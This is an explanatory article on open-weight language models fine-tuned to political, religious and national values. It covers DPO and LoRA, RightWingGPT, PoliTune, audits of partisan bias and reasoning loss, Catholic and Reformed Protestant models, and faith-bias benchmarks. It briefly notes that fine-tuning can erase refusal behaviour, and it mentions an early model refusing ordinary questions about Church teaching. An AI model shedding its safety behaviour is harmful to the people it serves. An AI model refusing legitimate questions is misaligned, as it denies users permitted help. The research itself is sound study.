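# Open-weight language models fine-tuned to ideologies, faiths and national values

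## What value-tuned models are and how they are made

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. These models are called open-weight, and well-known families include Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

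Value tuning is further training whose stated aim is to make an existing model express a particular ideology, faith or set of national values. Churches, companies, governments, activists and researchers have tuned open-weight models in this way. Some of these models produce arguments for a political camp, some answer as a member of a particular church would, and some express a state's official values.

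Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, want to know whether someone can replace a model's values without changing the rest of the model. Regulators and the companies that publish weights worry about how much control they keep over a model once someone else has downloaded it.

### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the word that came next in the text slightly more probable. A pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

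Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe the two further stages that usually turn such a model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning the developer pairs instructions with good responses and trains the model to give each response a high probability when the instruction comes up. In preference training the developer supplies two responses to the same instruction and marks one as better. An older method first trains a separate reward model to score responses, then trains the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the reward model. For each pair, it minimises

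−log σ( β [ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the better response and l the worse one. The model in training assigns a response the probability p, and a frozen copy of the model from before training assigns it p₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. At the first step p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2. The loss falls as w becomes more probable and l less probable, relative to the frozen copy.

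Developers use both stages to teach format, manners and safety behaviour (refusing or safely handling harmful requests). Someone who downloads the finished model and trains it on sermons therefore adjusts the same weights that produce the refusals.

In the cases that follow, "base model" means whichever existing model a builder started from, though engineers often use the term only for a model that has just been pretrained. Some of these starting models had already been through chat and safety training. A model that has only been pretrained has few refusals to lose, so a builder who starts from one cannot show much about whether refusals survive fine-tuning.

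### Ways to give a model an outlook

The easiest way to give a model particular values is to write a system prompt, instructions that the software places before the conversation (such as "answer as a faithful Lutheran"). This doesn't change the model's weights, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can delete the prompt.

Retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged. SJSU Library's *How It Works* describes the process for a university research assistant. The software searches scholarly databases using the user's question, then sends the question and the search results to a general-purpose OpenAI model, which writes an answer with references. To give such a system a different outlook, a builder changes the documents it searches. When those documents don't cover a question, the general model can still fall back on what its own developer taught it.

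The other methods do change the weights. Continued pretraining trains the model further to predict the next word, using a chosen body of text such as a movement's newspapers or a tradition's legal commentaries. It works well for teaching vocabulary, facts and tone, but running prose contains few examples of how to answer a question, so builders often follow it with supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs whose answers reflect the desired outlook. They can finish with preference training, in which they mark the answer that fits the outlook as the better one.

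Bhatia and colleagues measured how much each stage of fine-tuning changes the values a model expresses. They took pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved copies at intervals during training. They asked each copy 550 value-laden questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to every question. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was for, against or neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 judgements by hand and found 92% agreement.

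Most of the change in the models' values happened early in supervised fine-tuning. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with essentially all of the increase in the first 9% of training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, the probability of a neutral answer changed by only 0.01, but that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a position on immigration, so a builder who fine-tunes a model for another purpose can shift its politics without meaning to.

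Ordinary preference data moved the models less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the better and worse answers in a standard set tending to take the same side, so that comparing them gives almost no signal about values. When they built pairs that did differ in values, preference training reshaped the model, to an extent that depended on the algorithm. Even with an ordinary dataset, one method, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. These results suggest tuning values with demonstrations that express the intended position and, if preference pairs are used, choosing pairs whose answers disagree on the value being tuned.

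### LoRA: training a small correction

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the software has to store extra numbers for each weight it trains. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way round this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it at Microsoft. A model holds most of its weights in large grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W fixed and adds a correction to it:

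W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The builder picks a small number for the rank r. Multiplying B by A gives a grid the same size as W, so the correction can change every entry, but it can only vary along r independent directions. The constant α scales the correction up or down. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did before.

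*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8. The original matrix W contains 16,777,216 weights. The trained matrices B and A together contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, about 0.4% as many. With α set to 16, the scaling factor is 16/8, which doubles the product BA.

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. When they applied it at rank 4 to two of the matrices in each attention layer, the file they had to save shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA also cut the memory they needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They had guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has a low rank, and on GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough. However, they tested tasks such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries,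 and did not try to change a model's outlook.

A builder can publish the small file by itself for others to attach to the same base model, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of these files are public. The builder can instead add the correction to W. The merged model runs as fast as the base model, and nothing in its format marks it as modified. Anyone who has the correction can subtract it.

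### Four kinds of system behind one description

The claim that someone has "trained an AI on" a tradition is common in publicity in this area. It can describe at least four arrangements, which differ in whether anyone changed the model's weights and whether outsiders can access the result.

Value-tuned models with downloadable weights are the most useful as evidence, because anyone can run them and compare them with their base models. They include R1 1776, a retrained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and hobby projects such as pleyva2004's *scholastic-llm SFT-v2 @ iter 800 (Phase 2 final)*, a small model fine-tuned to write in a historical scholastic register. It carries a notice that it is a research experiment and not a theological authority.

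A company may also start from open weights and offer the result only through its own website or app. Gloo, which sells technology to churches, is an example. Outsiders can question a closed product, but they usually cannot tell how much of an answer comes from tuning and how much from a system prompt.

To make a closed fine-tune, the builder sends examples to a developer such as OpenAI, which trains a private copy of its own model and charges for access to it. The builder never holds the weights, so the model is available only as long as the developer chooses to host it. RightWingGPT, an early political demonstration, was made this way.

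The remaining products take a model somebody else trained and give it an outlook through retrieval and prompting. They may well be the best choice for their users, but they aren't evidence about value tuning, because they don't use it.

### Magisterium AI and Ephrem

Magisterium AI, a Catholic question-answering service from the company Longbeard, uses the last arrangement but is easily mistaken for one of the others. In *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, Ang (2025) reports, from company figures, that the service had 510,173 users and just over two million prompts between its launch in July 2023 and April 2025. Ang, a theologian in Rome, calls it a compound AI system, meaning several AI components working with a large database of Catholic texts.

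Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, described how the service was built in *What is Catholic AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The service launched with about 600 Church documents. Users soon brought personal troubles as well as questions of doctrine, and the system handled these troubles badly, so Longbeard added papal homilies and audiences, in which popes had applied doctrine to ordinary life. It also built small tools for facts that models got wrong, such as the day's Mass readings. The company changed the underlying general model several times. It began with OpenAI's, gave up on an early Google model that refused some questions about Church teaching, moved to Anthropic's Claude and then to Google's Gemini, and was running an open-weight model at the time of the interview. The service could keep its Catholic character through these changes because that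 character came from the documents, tools and prompts.

Press accounts blur the difference between training a model on documents and having it look them up. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) treated 27,000 Church documents as the only sources in the language model. Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics* correctly reported that the service relies on existing Gemini and GPT models, but then described it as "trained on" more than 32,000 texts. In a London lecture in December 2025, Sanders described a system that consults a curated database when a user asks a question, which means the documents inform the answer but did not shape the model's weights.

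Longbeard tried fine-tuning and dropped it. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that fine-tuning a model "cut it off at the knees" and that the results did not hold up across the wide range of unusual questions. He gave no measurements and has an alternative to promote, so this is one builder's experience rather than a finding. That alternative is Ephrem, a model Longbeard is training from scratch. Its second version had 3 billion parameters, and Sanders said it was 50% ahead of the next comparable model on Longbeard's own test of fidelity to Church teaching. He acknowledged that the model needed large amounts of outside data to reason and to handle many languages, and that this data then had to coexist with the Catholic material. In the lecture, Sanders described a model small enough to run on a home computer that would also check larger models' answers against Catholic teaching before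 the user saw them.

Sanders had hoped to finish a third version by the end of the year of the interview. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) gives 2027 as the launch year. Ephrem is not strictly a value-tuned model, because nobody changed the values of a base model to make it. Its maker also built the benchmark used to score its fidelity. Shiner's *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Sanders himself asked for a better one, an authoritative Catholic benchmark that a Vatican commission would help establish.

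### What to measure

Sanders complains that fine-tuning made the model less capable and that its good behaviour failed on unfamiliar questions. A tuned model could easily have one of these problems without the other. So separability, the extent to which a builder can change a model's expressed values without changing anything else, is better treated as several measurements than as a single yes or no.

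The simplest of them is how many examples and how much computing and money the tuning requires. A low price shows that the values a model expresses are easy to change, but not that the change is deep. Published prices also often leave out the labour of writing the examples.

Testers check whether a model kept its abilities after tuning by running the same benchmarks on the tuned model and its base. Bhatia and colleagues saw no loss on four standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad exam across academic subjects. This conflicts somewhat with Sanders's experience but does not refute it, because they trained raw pretrained models on general-purpose data, whereas Longbeard wanted exact doctrine, and a multiple-choice exam may miss damage that shows up in a long pastoral answer.

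Spread is a change in a model's answers on topics that the training examples did not cover. If a builder tunes a model on abortion and its answers on taxation also shift, the two views were not separate inside the model. Builders want some spread because they cannot write an example for every question users will ask, but the interesting cases are the unintended ones.

A value-tuned model's outlook is durable if it persists when questions are rephrased, when a user argues with the model at length, when a system prompt contradicts it, and when someone else trains the model further. In a published model, the outlook also has to persist after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

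Safety behaviour needs a separate test because a benchmark of exam questions contains no harmful requests, so a model could lose every refusal and keep its full score. A good test distinguishes between kinds of refusal as well as counting them. A church that trains a model to explain its teaching on marriage instead of refusing has done something different from a builder whose model now gives instructions for making a weapon.

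These measurements usually rely on what a model writes when asked for its view. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average tendency to support, oppose or stay neutral in its answers. But models may not act on the values they state. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models' answers on a standard values questionnaire, the PVQ-40, with their choices in concrete scenarios, and found only a modest correspondence. Humans showed the same gap. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested 4,941 scenarios and found that models' stated values did not reliably carry over into the dialogue they then wrote, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Auditing and rewriting the finished dialogue narrowed the gap more dependably than correcting the reasoning.

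Both tests still consist of text about imagined situations. A model that books appointments, screens job applicants or moderates a forum makes decisions that no questionnaire covers, so a builder who has tuned it to express a creed does not yet know whether it will follow that creed in such work.

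## RightWingGPT and the politically tuned models that followed

In early 2023 David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them classified its answers as left-leaning. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes how he then fine-tuned a related OpenAI model to give right-leaning answers and called it RightWingGPT. Later work on politically tuned models often starts from this experiment, but RightWingGPT's weights were never openly released.

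### Rozado's three models

Rozado started from Davinci, a large model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series. In his original announcement, quoted at length in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, he says he collected 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political orientation tests, plus 489 longer answers to political questions. The later brief gives 224 longer answers and doesn't explain the difference. He curated the answers by hand, drawing partly on writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He then used another OpenAI model to reword the questions and answers, which enlarged the set to 5,282 pairs. The computing for trial runs, training and testing cost less than $300, not counting his own labour.

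The Marginal Revolution blog post *RightWingGPT* reproduces Rozado's list of the positions he wanted the model to take. It was meant to favour the traditional family, Christian morality, low taxes and light regulation, and to oppose legalising drugs. It was also meant to be patriotic, to support larger defence budgets and military intervention abroad, and to accept some loss of civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism. Rozado chose these positions as a rough mirror image of ChatGPT's answers, so they don't necessarily match those of any existing conservative movement. The training examples covered so many subjects at once that the experiment could not show, as later economics-only training did, whether training on one subject shifts views on others.

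RightWingGPT consistently chose right-of-centre answers on orientation tests that Rozado had kept out of the training data, so it had learned more than a list of answers, although it had seen hundreds of similar questions. People he invited to a private demonstration agreed that its longer replies also leaned right. Rozado never released the model publicly, though he let The New York Times try it, according to a passage from the newspaper in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*. Training was cheap, but he could not afford to host the model for the public.

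In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, another closed OpenAI model, and far more text. He trained the new RightWingGPT on 31,848 passages, including articles from National Review and The American Conservative and excerpts from books by Scruton and Sowell. He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 passages from sources including The Atlantic, The New Yorker and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. A third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on 14,293 passages, partly from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank that tries to integrate left-wing and right-wing perspectives. Rozado supplemented all three sets with answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written in the desired style.

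Rozado gave 24 ordinary chat models 11 political orientation tests, ten times each. On the Political Compass, which scores economic and social views from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.69 on the economic scale (left-wing) and −4.19 on the social scale (libertarian). Fine-tuning moved RightWingGPT into the right-leaning regions of the tests and LeftWingGPT about as far the other way, while DepolarizingGPT scored near the centre. Rozado warns that a central score can come from moderate opinions or from strong opinions that cancel out. He takes DepolarizingGPT's score to reflect moderate opinions because he designed the model to be moderate.

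A public website let visitors question all three models, but their weights stayed closed too. Rozado measured only their politics, so his experiments don't show how the tuning affected their other abilities.

### PoliTune

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) ran a similar experiment on two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and published their code and data. They took right-leaning posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and left-leaning posts from a research collection of Reddit posts, using only forums that the collection's compilers had categorised as Democratic.

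They cleaned the posts with a larger open-weight model, Llama 3 70B, which discarded those that contained no real discussion or did not fit the intended ideology. For each remaining post, the model wrote an instruction that the post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning pairs for supervised fine-tuning.

Training on these pairs shifted the models' politics, but it also made them write like people arguing on social media. When asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, one tuned Llama replied "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy", though the reason it gave supports the opposite view. A Mistral model trained on the Reddit posts called itself a libertarian and ended its answer with a stray "can't afford it".

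Agiza and colleagues therefore used the posts only as prompts for new text. Llama 3 70B wrote two answers to each instruction, one that fitted the ideology and one that opposed it. The team trained on these pairs with DPO, using 2,800 examples for the right and 2,300 for the left. They used LoRA at rank 16 so that the training could run on a single graphics processor. The resulting answers were longer, more orderly and better argued, at least in the published examples.

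Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024) describes each of these pairs as a right-leaning view set against a left-leaning one. In one published example, however, the question is how to make sure sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected answer recommends cross-checking several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites. Training on enough pairs like this could make a model less inclined to check facts, as well as more conservative.

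During training, Agiza and colleagues regularly asked each model five questions, one of them a duplicate, about its ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The team also gave the models the Political Compass test. On both measures, the models moved towards the side they were trained on. Training on unstructured text, without instructions, worked much less well. The team reported no benchmark of general ability and did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

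### Five positions in US politics

A campaign or a propagandist might want something more specific than left or right. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained separate models for five positions: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right. They used Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits and training with LoRA allowed them to do this on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

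Their examples came from real politicians' statements, so they first had to place the politicians on a scale. They did this with records of which members of Congress had co-sponsored one another's bills. In a square grid P, the entry P[i, j] counts how often member i co-sponsored a bill by member j. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the grid into its main patterns:

P = USVᵀ

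The first pattern in V mostly reflects how active a member is, and the second usually corresponds to ideology. On the resulting scale, which runs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, Kamala Harris scores 0.066. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide the scale into five groups. GPT-4o then rewrote the politicians' statements as first-person opinions and wrote a neutral question for each.

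The models learned to answer these questions, fill gaps in party manifestos, rank statements by how well they fitted a position, and identify the subjects of bills. Training gave each model a broad leaning first, then a specific position.

Fine-tuning separated distant positions much better than prompting did. When the researchers only told untuned models which position to adopt, the progressive and centrist versions differed by 2.44 points on the economic axis of the Political Compass. After fine-tuning, they differed by 7.38 points. Neighbouring positions remained hard to tell apart. The tuned progressive and left-wing models differed by only 1.03 points and the two right-wing models by 1.88, and neither difference was statistically significant. Naming the position in a tuned model's prompt added little.

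Paschalides and colleagues also asked the models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, and scored the choices as if the models were members of Congress. This is closer to a real decision than answering a questionnaire. Tuning had mixed effects. It moved the centrist Llama's score from 0.376 to 0.461, close to the human centrists' average of 0.452. But the progressive Llama had scored 0.111 with a prompt alone, almost exactly the human progressives' average of 0.114, and tuning moved it to 0.263, slightly to the right of the average for ordinary left-wing members. Training that made progressive models' questionnaire answers more radical had therefore made this model's choices on bills more moderate. The prompts also named the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model could have done fairly well by following party labels.

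### An audit based on Habermas

*A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026) examines the drawbacks of political tuning. Mostagir and Reda also worked on PoliTune, so they were partly auditing their own method.

Korver and colleagues took their criteria from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguishes communication that seeks mutual understanding from communication that seeks only to influence the listener. Someone seeking mutual understanding implicitly claims that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it respects shared norms. They measured truth by accuracy on factual questions, sincerity by consistent expression of the assigned ideology, and respect for norms by fair treatment of people on both sides. They added persuasiveness as a fourth measure. Consistency is a weak measure of sincerity, since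 a model can express an assigned ideology consistently whether or not it has any views of its own.

Korver and colleagues audited seven models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on PoliTune's preference data, and also used a system prompt to tell the original versions to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. They tested the other five models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B, Grok 2 and GPT-4.1, with role-play alone.

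Fine-tuning and role-play both changed the models' politics. The untuned models were slightly left of centre, and role-played versions stayed further left than fine-tuned versions of the same model, whether the target was left-wing or right-wing. Korver and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is more effective because it changes the underlying leaning, whereas role-play keeps it. Their conclusion is convincing for the right-wing models, but it is less clear why a left-wing model that scores further left should count as worse aligned.

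Korver and colleagues define bias as treating people worse because of their politics. In one test, the models completed descriptions of 40 invented Americans, each presented once as a liberal and once as a conservative, and the researchers compared how positive the two sets of completions were. In another, the models completed sentences about famous politicians, and other language models rated the results for toxicity, which the researchers defined as constant criticism, insults and lack of empathy. Both gaps in the table are on a scale from −10 to 10, where negative numbers mean that a model treated conservatives worse and positive numbers mean that it treated liberals worse.

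| Model and method | Sentiment gap, left version | Sentiment gap, right version | Toxicity gap, left version | Toxicity gap, right version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | −0.50 | 1.00 | −2.41 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, role-played | −1.62 | 1.50 | −4.04 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | −1.25 | 0.50 | −0.73 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B, role-played | −3.25 | 2.50 | −0.97 | 0.13 |

Fine-tuning produced smaller sentiment gaps than role-play in every comparison. It also reduced the toxicity gap for Llama, but the results for Mistral were mixed. Role-play may exaggerate the gaps because an instruction to act as a partisan invites caricature, while the tuned models learned from composed paragraphs about policy. The toxicity ratings are rough, since their correlation with human volunteers' ratings was only 0.51.

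The tuned models scored lower than the untuned ones on two sets of questions that Korver and colleagues took from the MMLU exam, on formal logic and logical fallacies. The untuned Llama answered 61.1% correctly, its left-wing version 51.2% and its right-wing version 60.9%. The untuned Mistral scored 50.6%, its left-wing version 45.0% and its right-wing version 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Korver and colleagues suspect that the quality of the training data caused the lower scores. But the same right-wing data had almost no effect on Llama's score, so the damage must also depend on the model or on details of the training run. They reported no logic scores for the role-played models, so the conclusion that tuned models reason less well than role-played ones assumes that a one-sentence prompt doesn't impair a model's logic.

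Tuning also tended to reduce accuracy on political questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The right-wing Mistral again did worst, but the models tuned to the left improved on the politically sensitive questions. Across all the models, those that scored further right tended to be less accurate on those questions, with correlations between −0.51 and −0.60. Korver and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect norms built into the benchmark.

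In a test of persuasion, 192 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, said how far they agreed with statements about abortion law, universal healthcare and a carbon tax before and after reading a model's argument. Models that wrote more angrily or toxically about politicians tended to change readers' opinions more, with a correlation of 0.64. There was no similar link between toxicity and how strongly a model expressed its ideology. A developer could therefore, in principle, make a model firmly partisan without making it abusive, though an abusive model might persuade more people.

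All the tuned models in the audit were small and trained on a single source of data, so the drawbacks of tuning might be smaller or greater with larger models or different data. The audit also didn't test harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether political tuning makes models less likely to refuse them.

### Do political tests measure anything?

These studies rely heavily on political orientation tests, and some researchers doubt that such tests reveal much about a language model. The dispute has practical consequences because the US government requires the models it buys to be ideologically neutral.

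Most orientation tests make a model choose from a fixed list of answers, which people rarely ask chatbots to do. According to *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025), Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models give substantively different answers when they can write freely. Wording also affects the answers. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes pairs of questions to which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave answers implying opposite positions.

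Models also often decline to answer political questions. Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 political statements and asked six models how far they agreed with each, collecting 105 free-text answers per model to every statement. Another language model then sorted the answers into four levels of agreement or marked them as declining to answer. GPT-3.5 declined 92.55% of the time and the small Llama 3.2 1B 55.02%. Versions that the researchers had tuned to the left or right declined between 0.42% and 12.56% of the time.

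To keep avoidance separate from opinion, they first modelled the probability that a model declines a given statement, using a formula from psychological testing:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, β is the value of θ at which it declines this statement half the time, and α measures how sharply the statement separates evasive models from forthcoming ones. Wachter and colleagues then estimated a left-right score from the remaining answers. The untuned models scored between the left-wing and right-wing versions, and they conclude that off-the-shelf models are less biased than earlier studies had suggested. This is an easy test of balance, though, because the models at either end were deliberately made partisan.

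The low rates of avoidance can't be attributed to tuning alone either. In the published version of the paper, Wachter and colleagues disclose that system prompts told the tuned models to reflect progressive or conservative values, while the untuned models were told only that they were conversational assistants. This may account for much of the difference.

Rozado had answered part of the objection in his 2024 paper. If models answered at random, their scores would change from one attempt to the next. He had varied the wording around each question and repeated every test ten times, and the scores typically varied by only about 8%. When he stopped pressing the chat models to choose an answer, and changed two other settings, the share of unusable replies rose from 11% to 20%, but the scores hardly changed. He conceded, however, that the objection to fixed choices had some merit. A model can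 pick the same option every time and still write something different when it isn't given a list of options. The results also varied by test, with the Nolan Test classifying most of the chat models as centrist and most of the other tests placing them on the left.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined orientation tests with three measures of open-ended writing. Rozado had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He used GPT-4o mini to rate whether the recommendations leaned left or right, and how favourably the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.

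The third measure avoids an AI judge altogether. From speeches in the US Congress, Rozado extracted 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "southern border". He then compared how often each phrase occurred in a model's writing and in each party's speeches. For this he used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of frequencies match and grows as they differ:

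score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means the model writes more like a Democrat. As a check, Rozado applied the phrase lists to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The outlets' use of partisan phrases correlated at 0.80 with their ratings by AllSides, a company that classifies media bias.

On all four measures, ordinary chat models leaned left, and LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT leaned in their intended directions. When Rozado combined the measures, the two tuned models were closer to the ends of the political spectrum than any other model he tested. This is good evidence that political tuning affects what a model writes as well as how it answers test questions, but it does not establish how far a particular model has moved. LeftWingGPT used many more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, but RightWingGPT favoured Republican phrases only slightly.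 Rozado suggests that LeftWingGPT may be more partisan, or that phrases such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than "balanced budget". A third possibility is that tuning changed RightWingGPT's conclusions more than its vocabulary, in which case someone judging it by its use of party language could underestimate how far right its recommendations were.

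## A Reformed Protestant model and other Christian releases

Reformed Protestants, whose tradition goes back to John Calvin, have written precise statements of their beliefs for centuries. Many of their catechisms present doctrine as questions and answers, the format that supervised fine-tuning needs. In June 2026 OpenScriptura, an open-source project, released *Qwen3-8B Reformed PT-BR v0.1*, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for Brazilian Portuguese that it had trained partly on such texts. The licence lets anyone download the model, change it and use it commercially. The project tested both the base model and the tuned model on benchmarks designed by others, which few builders of religious models do.

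### How OpenScriptura trained the model

OpenScriptura used 3,024 training examples, all in Portuguese. It took 839 from confessions and catechisms, and language models produced 2,129 more by annotating sermons and other theological texts. Pastors reviewed a final 60. These figures add up to 3,028, and the project doesn't explain the difference. The examples teach doctrines such as predestination, the belief that God has chosen who will be saved.

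The project trained with LoRA. It first ran four trials on a rented gaming graphics card, testing two ranks with each of two learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights). Rank made the larger difference. The best trial used rank 64, four times the rank in PoliTune's political models, with α at 128, so the scaling factor α/r was 2. OpenScriptura did the final training on a faster rented processor and puts the cost at about $11 to $16 per model, which seems to cover only computing, not the pastors' time. The training used far too little computing to reach the threshold at which EU rules treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one.

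The model comes with a system prompt that contains the Reformed confessional standards. OpenScriptura tells users always to include this prompt, because without it the model runs outside the conditions it was trained for. Users who include it therefore get Reformed answers from both the weights and the prompt. OpenScriptura also says that fine-tuning "shapes form, not facts", and advises users to check Bible references, dates and quotations elsewhere.

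### Two tests of how models treat religion

Both of OpenScriptura's benchmarks come from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). Its researchers work at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, whose religious affiliations include Baptist, Latter-day Saint and Catholic (Deseret News, *Studies find religious bias in AI models*, 2026).

The religious representation benchmark measures whether a model brings up religion when the user hasn't. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. They began with 837,989 real ChatGPT conversations and used language models to find serious personal questions that did not mention religion, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity. Members of faith communities wrote others. The researchers asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect an answer to refer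 to religious ideas, practices or leaders. Their ratings averaged about 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "maybe".

A judge model scores each answer from 0 (no religion) to 4 (religion dominates). Wingate and colleagues found that the 27 models they tested mentioned religion in 8.4% of answers on average. But the researchers had kept only the 150 of their original 343 questions on which the models differed most from what people expected, so the low average doesn't show how often models leave out religion in general.

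Some of their examples are also debatable. GPT-5.4 advised a user who regretted a year of mistakes to consider talking to a therapist, counsellor, spiritual adviser or mentor. The judge scored this answer 0, although answers that mention a religious leader are supposed to get full credit. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 gave the scientific estimate. Wingate and colleagues call this an omission because many people see the question as religious, but the user may have wanted only a number.

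They conclude that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions, such as what happens after death, than for practical ones, such as how to cope with grief. Their results for the final 150 questions don't fully support this, because grief was among the themes on which models mentioned religion most.

In the conversion bias benchmark, from *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user tells a model that they have belonged to one religion all their life and now feel drawn to another. The benchmark covers 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gives 14 × 13 = 182 possible conversions. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1, for strongly discouraging the conversion, to 7, for strongly encouraging it, with 4 as neutral. Six people also scored a sample of 28 answers, and GPT-5.4's scores were within one point of theirs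 in 88% of comparisons.

For each religion r, the researchers averaged the scores for joining it, J, and for leaving it, L, and took the difference:

Δ(r) = J(r) − L(r)

A positive score means that models encourage people to join a religion more than to leave it. Across 20 models, Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism scored highest, while Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism scored lowest. For example, GPT-5.4 told a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses not to commit quickly and warned of shunning, but called another Protestant's interest in Orthodox Christianity "serious and meaningful".

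Israelsen and colleagues don't treat every such difference as bias, since some religions demand more of their members and some don't accept converts. But they want models to be consistent, either by urging caution about every conversion or by supporting them all. OpenScriptura instead used the benchmark to check that its model was no longer neutral, so it counted as a success a result that CEFE-AI would regard as a problem.

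### Scores before and after tuning

OpenScriptura tested Qwen3-8B and the tuned model on the same questions, in English and in a Portuguese translation, with identical settings and no system prompt. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the answers using CEFE-AI's instructions, whereas CEFE-AI used Gemini 3.1 Pro for religious representation and GPT-5.4 for conversion. The scores are therefore good evidence of how much tuning changed the model, but they aren't directly comparable with CEFE-AI's scores for other models.

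| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Religious representation in English, average from 0 to 4 | 0.147 | 0.227 |
| Religious representation in Portuguese, average from 0 to 4 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| English answers with any religious content | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Portuguese answers with any religious content | 6.7% | 20.8% |
| Conversion score in English, average from 1 to 7 | 3.694 | 3.499 |

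The increase in religious representation in English was not statistically significant (p = 0.152). With 150 questions, a rise from 12.7% to 13.3% means that the tuned model mentioned religion in 20 answers instead of 19.

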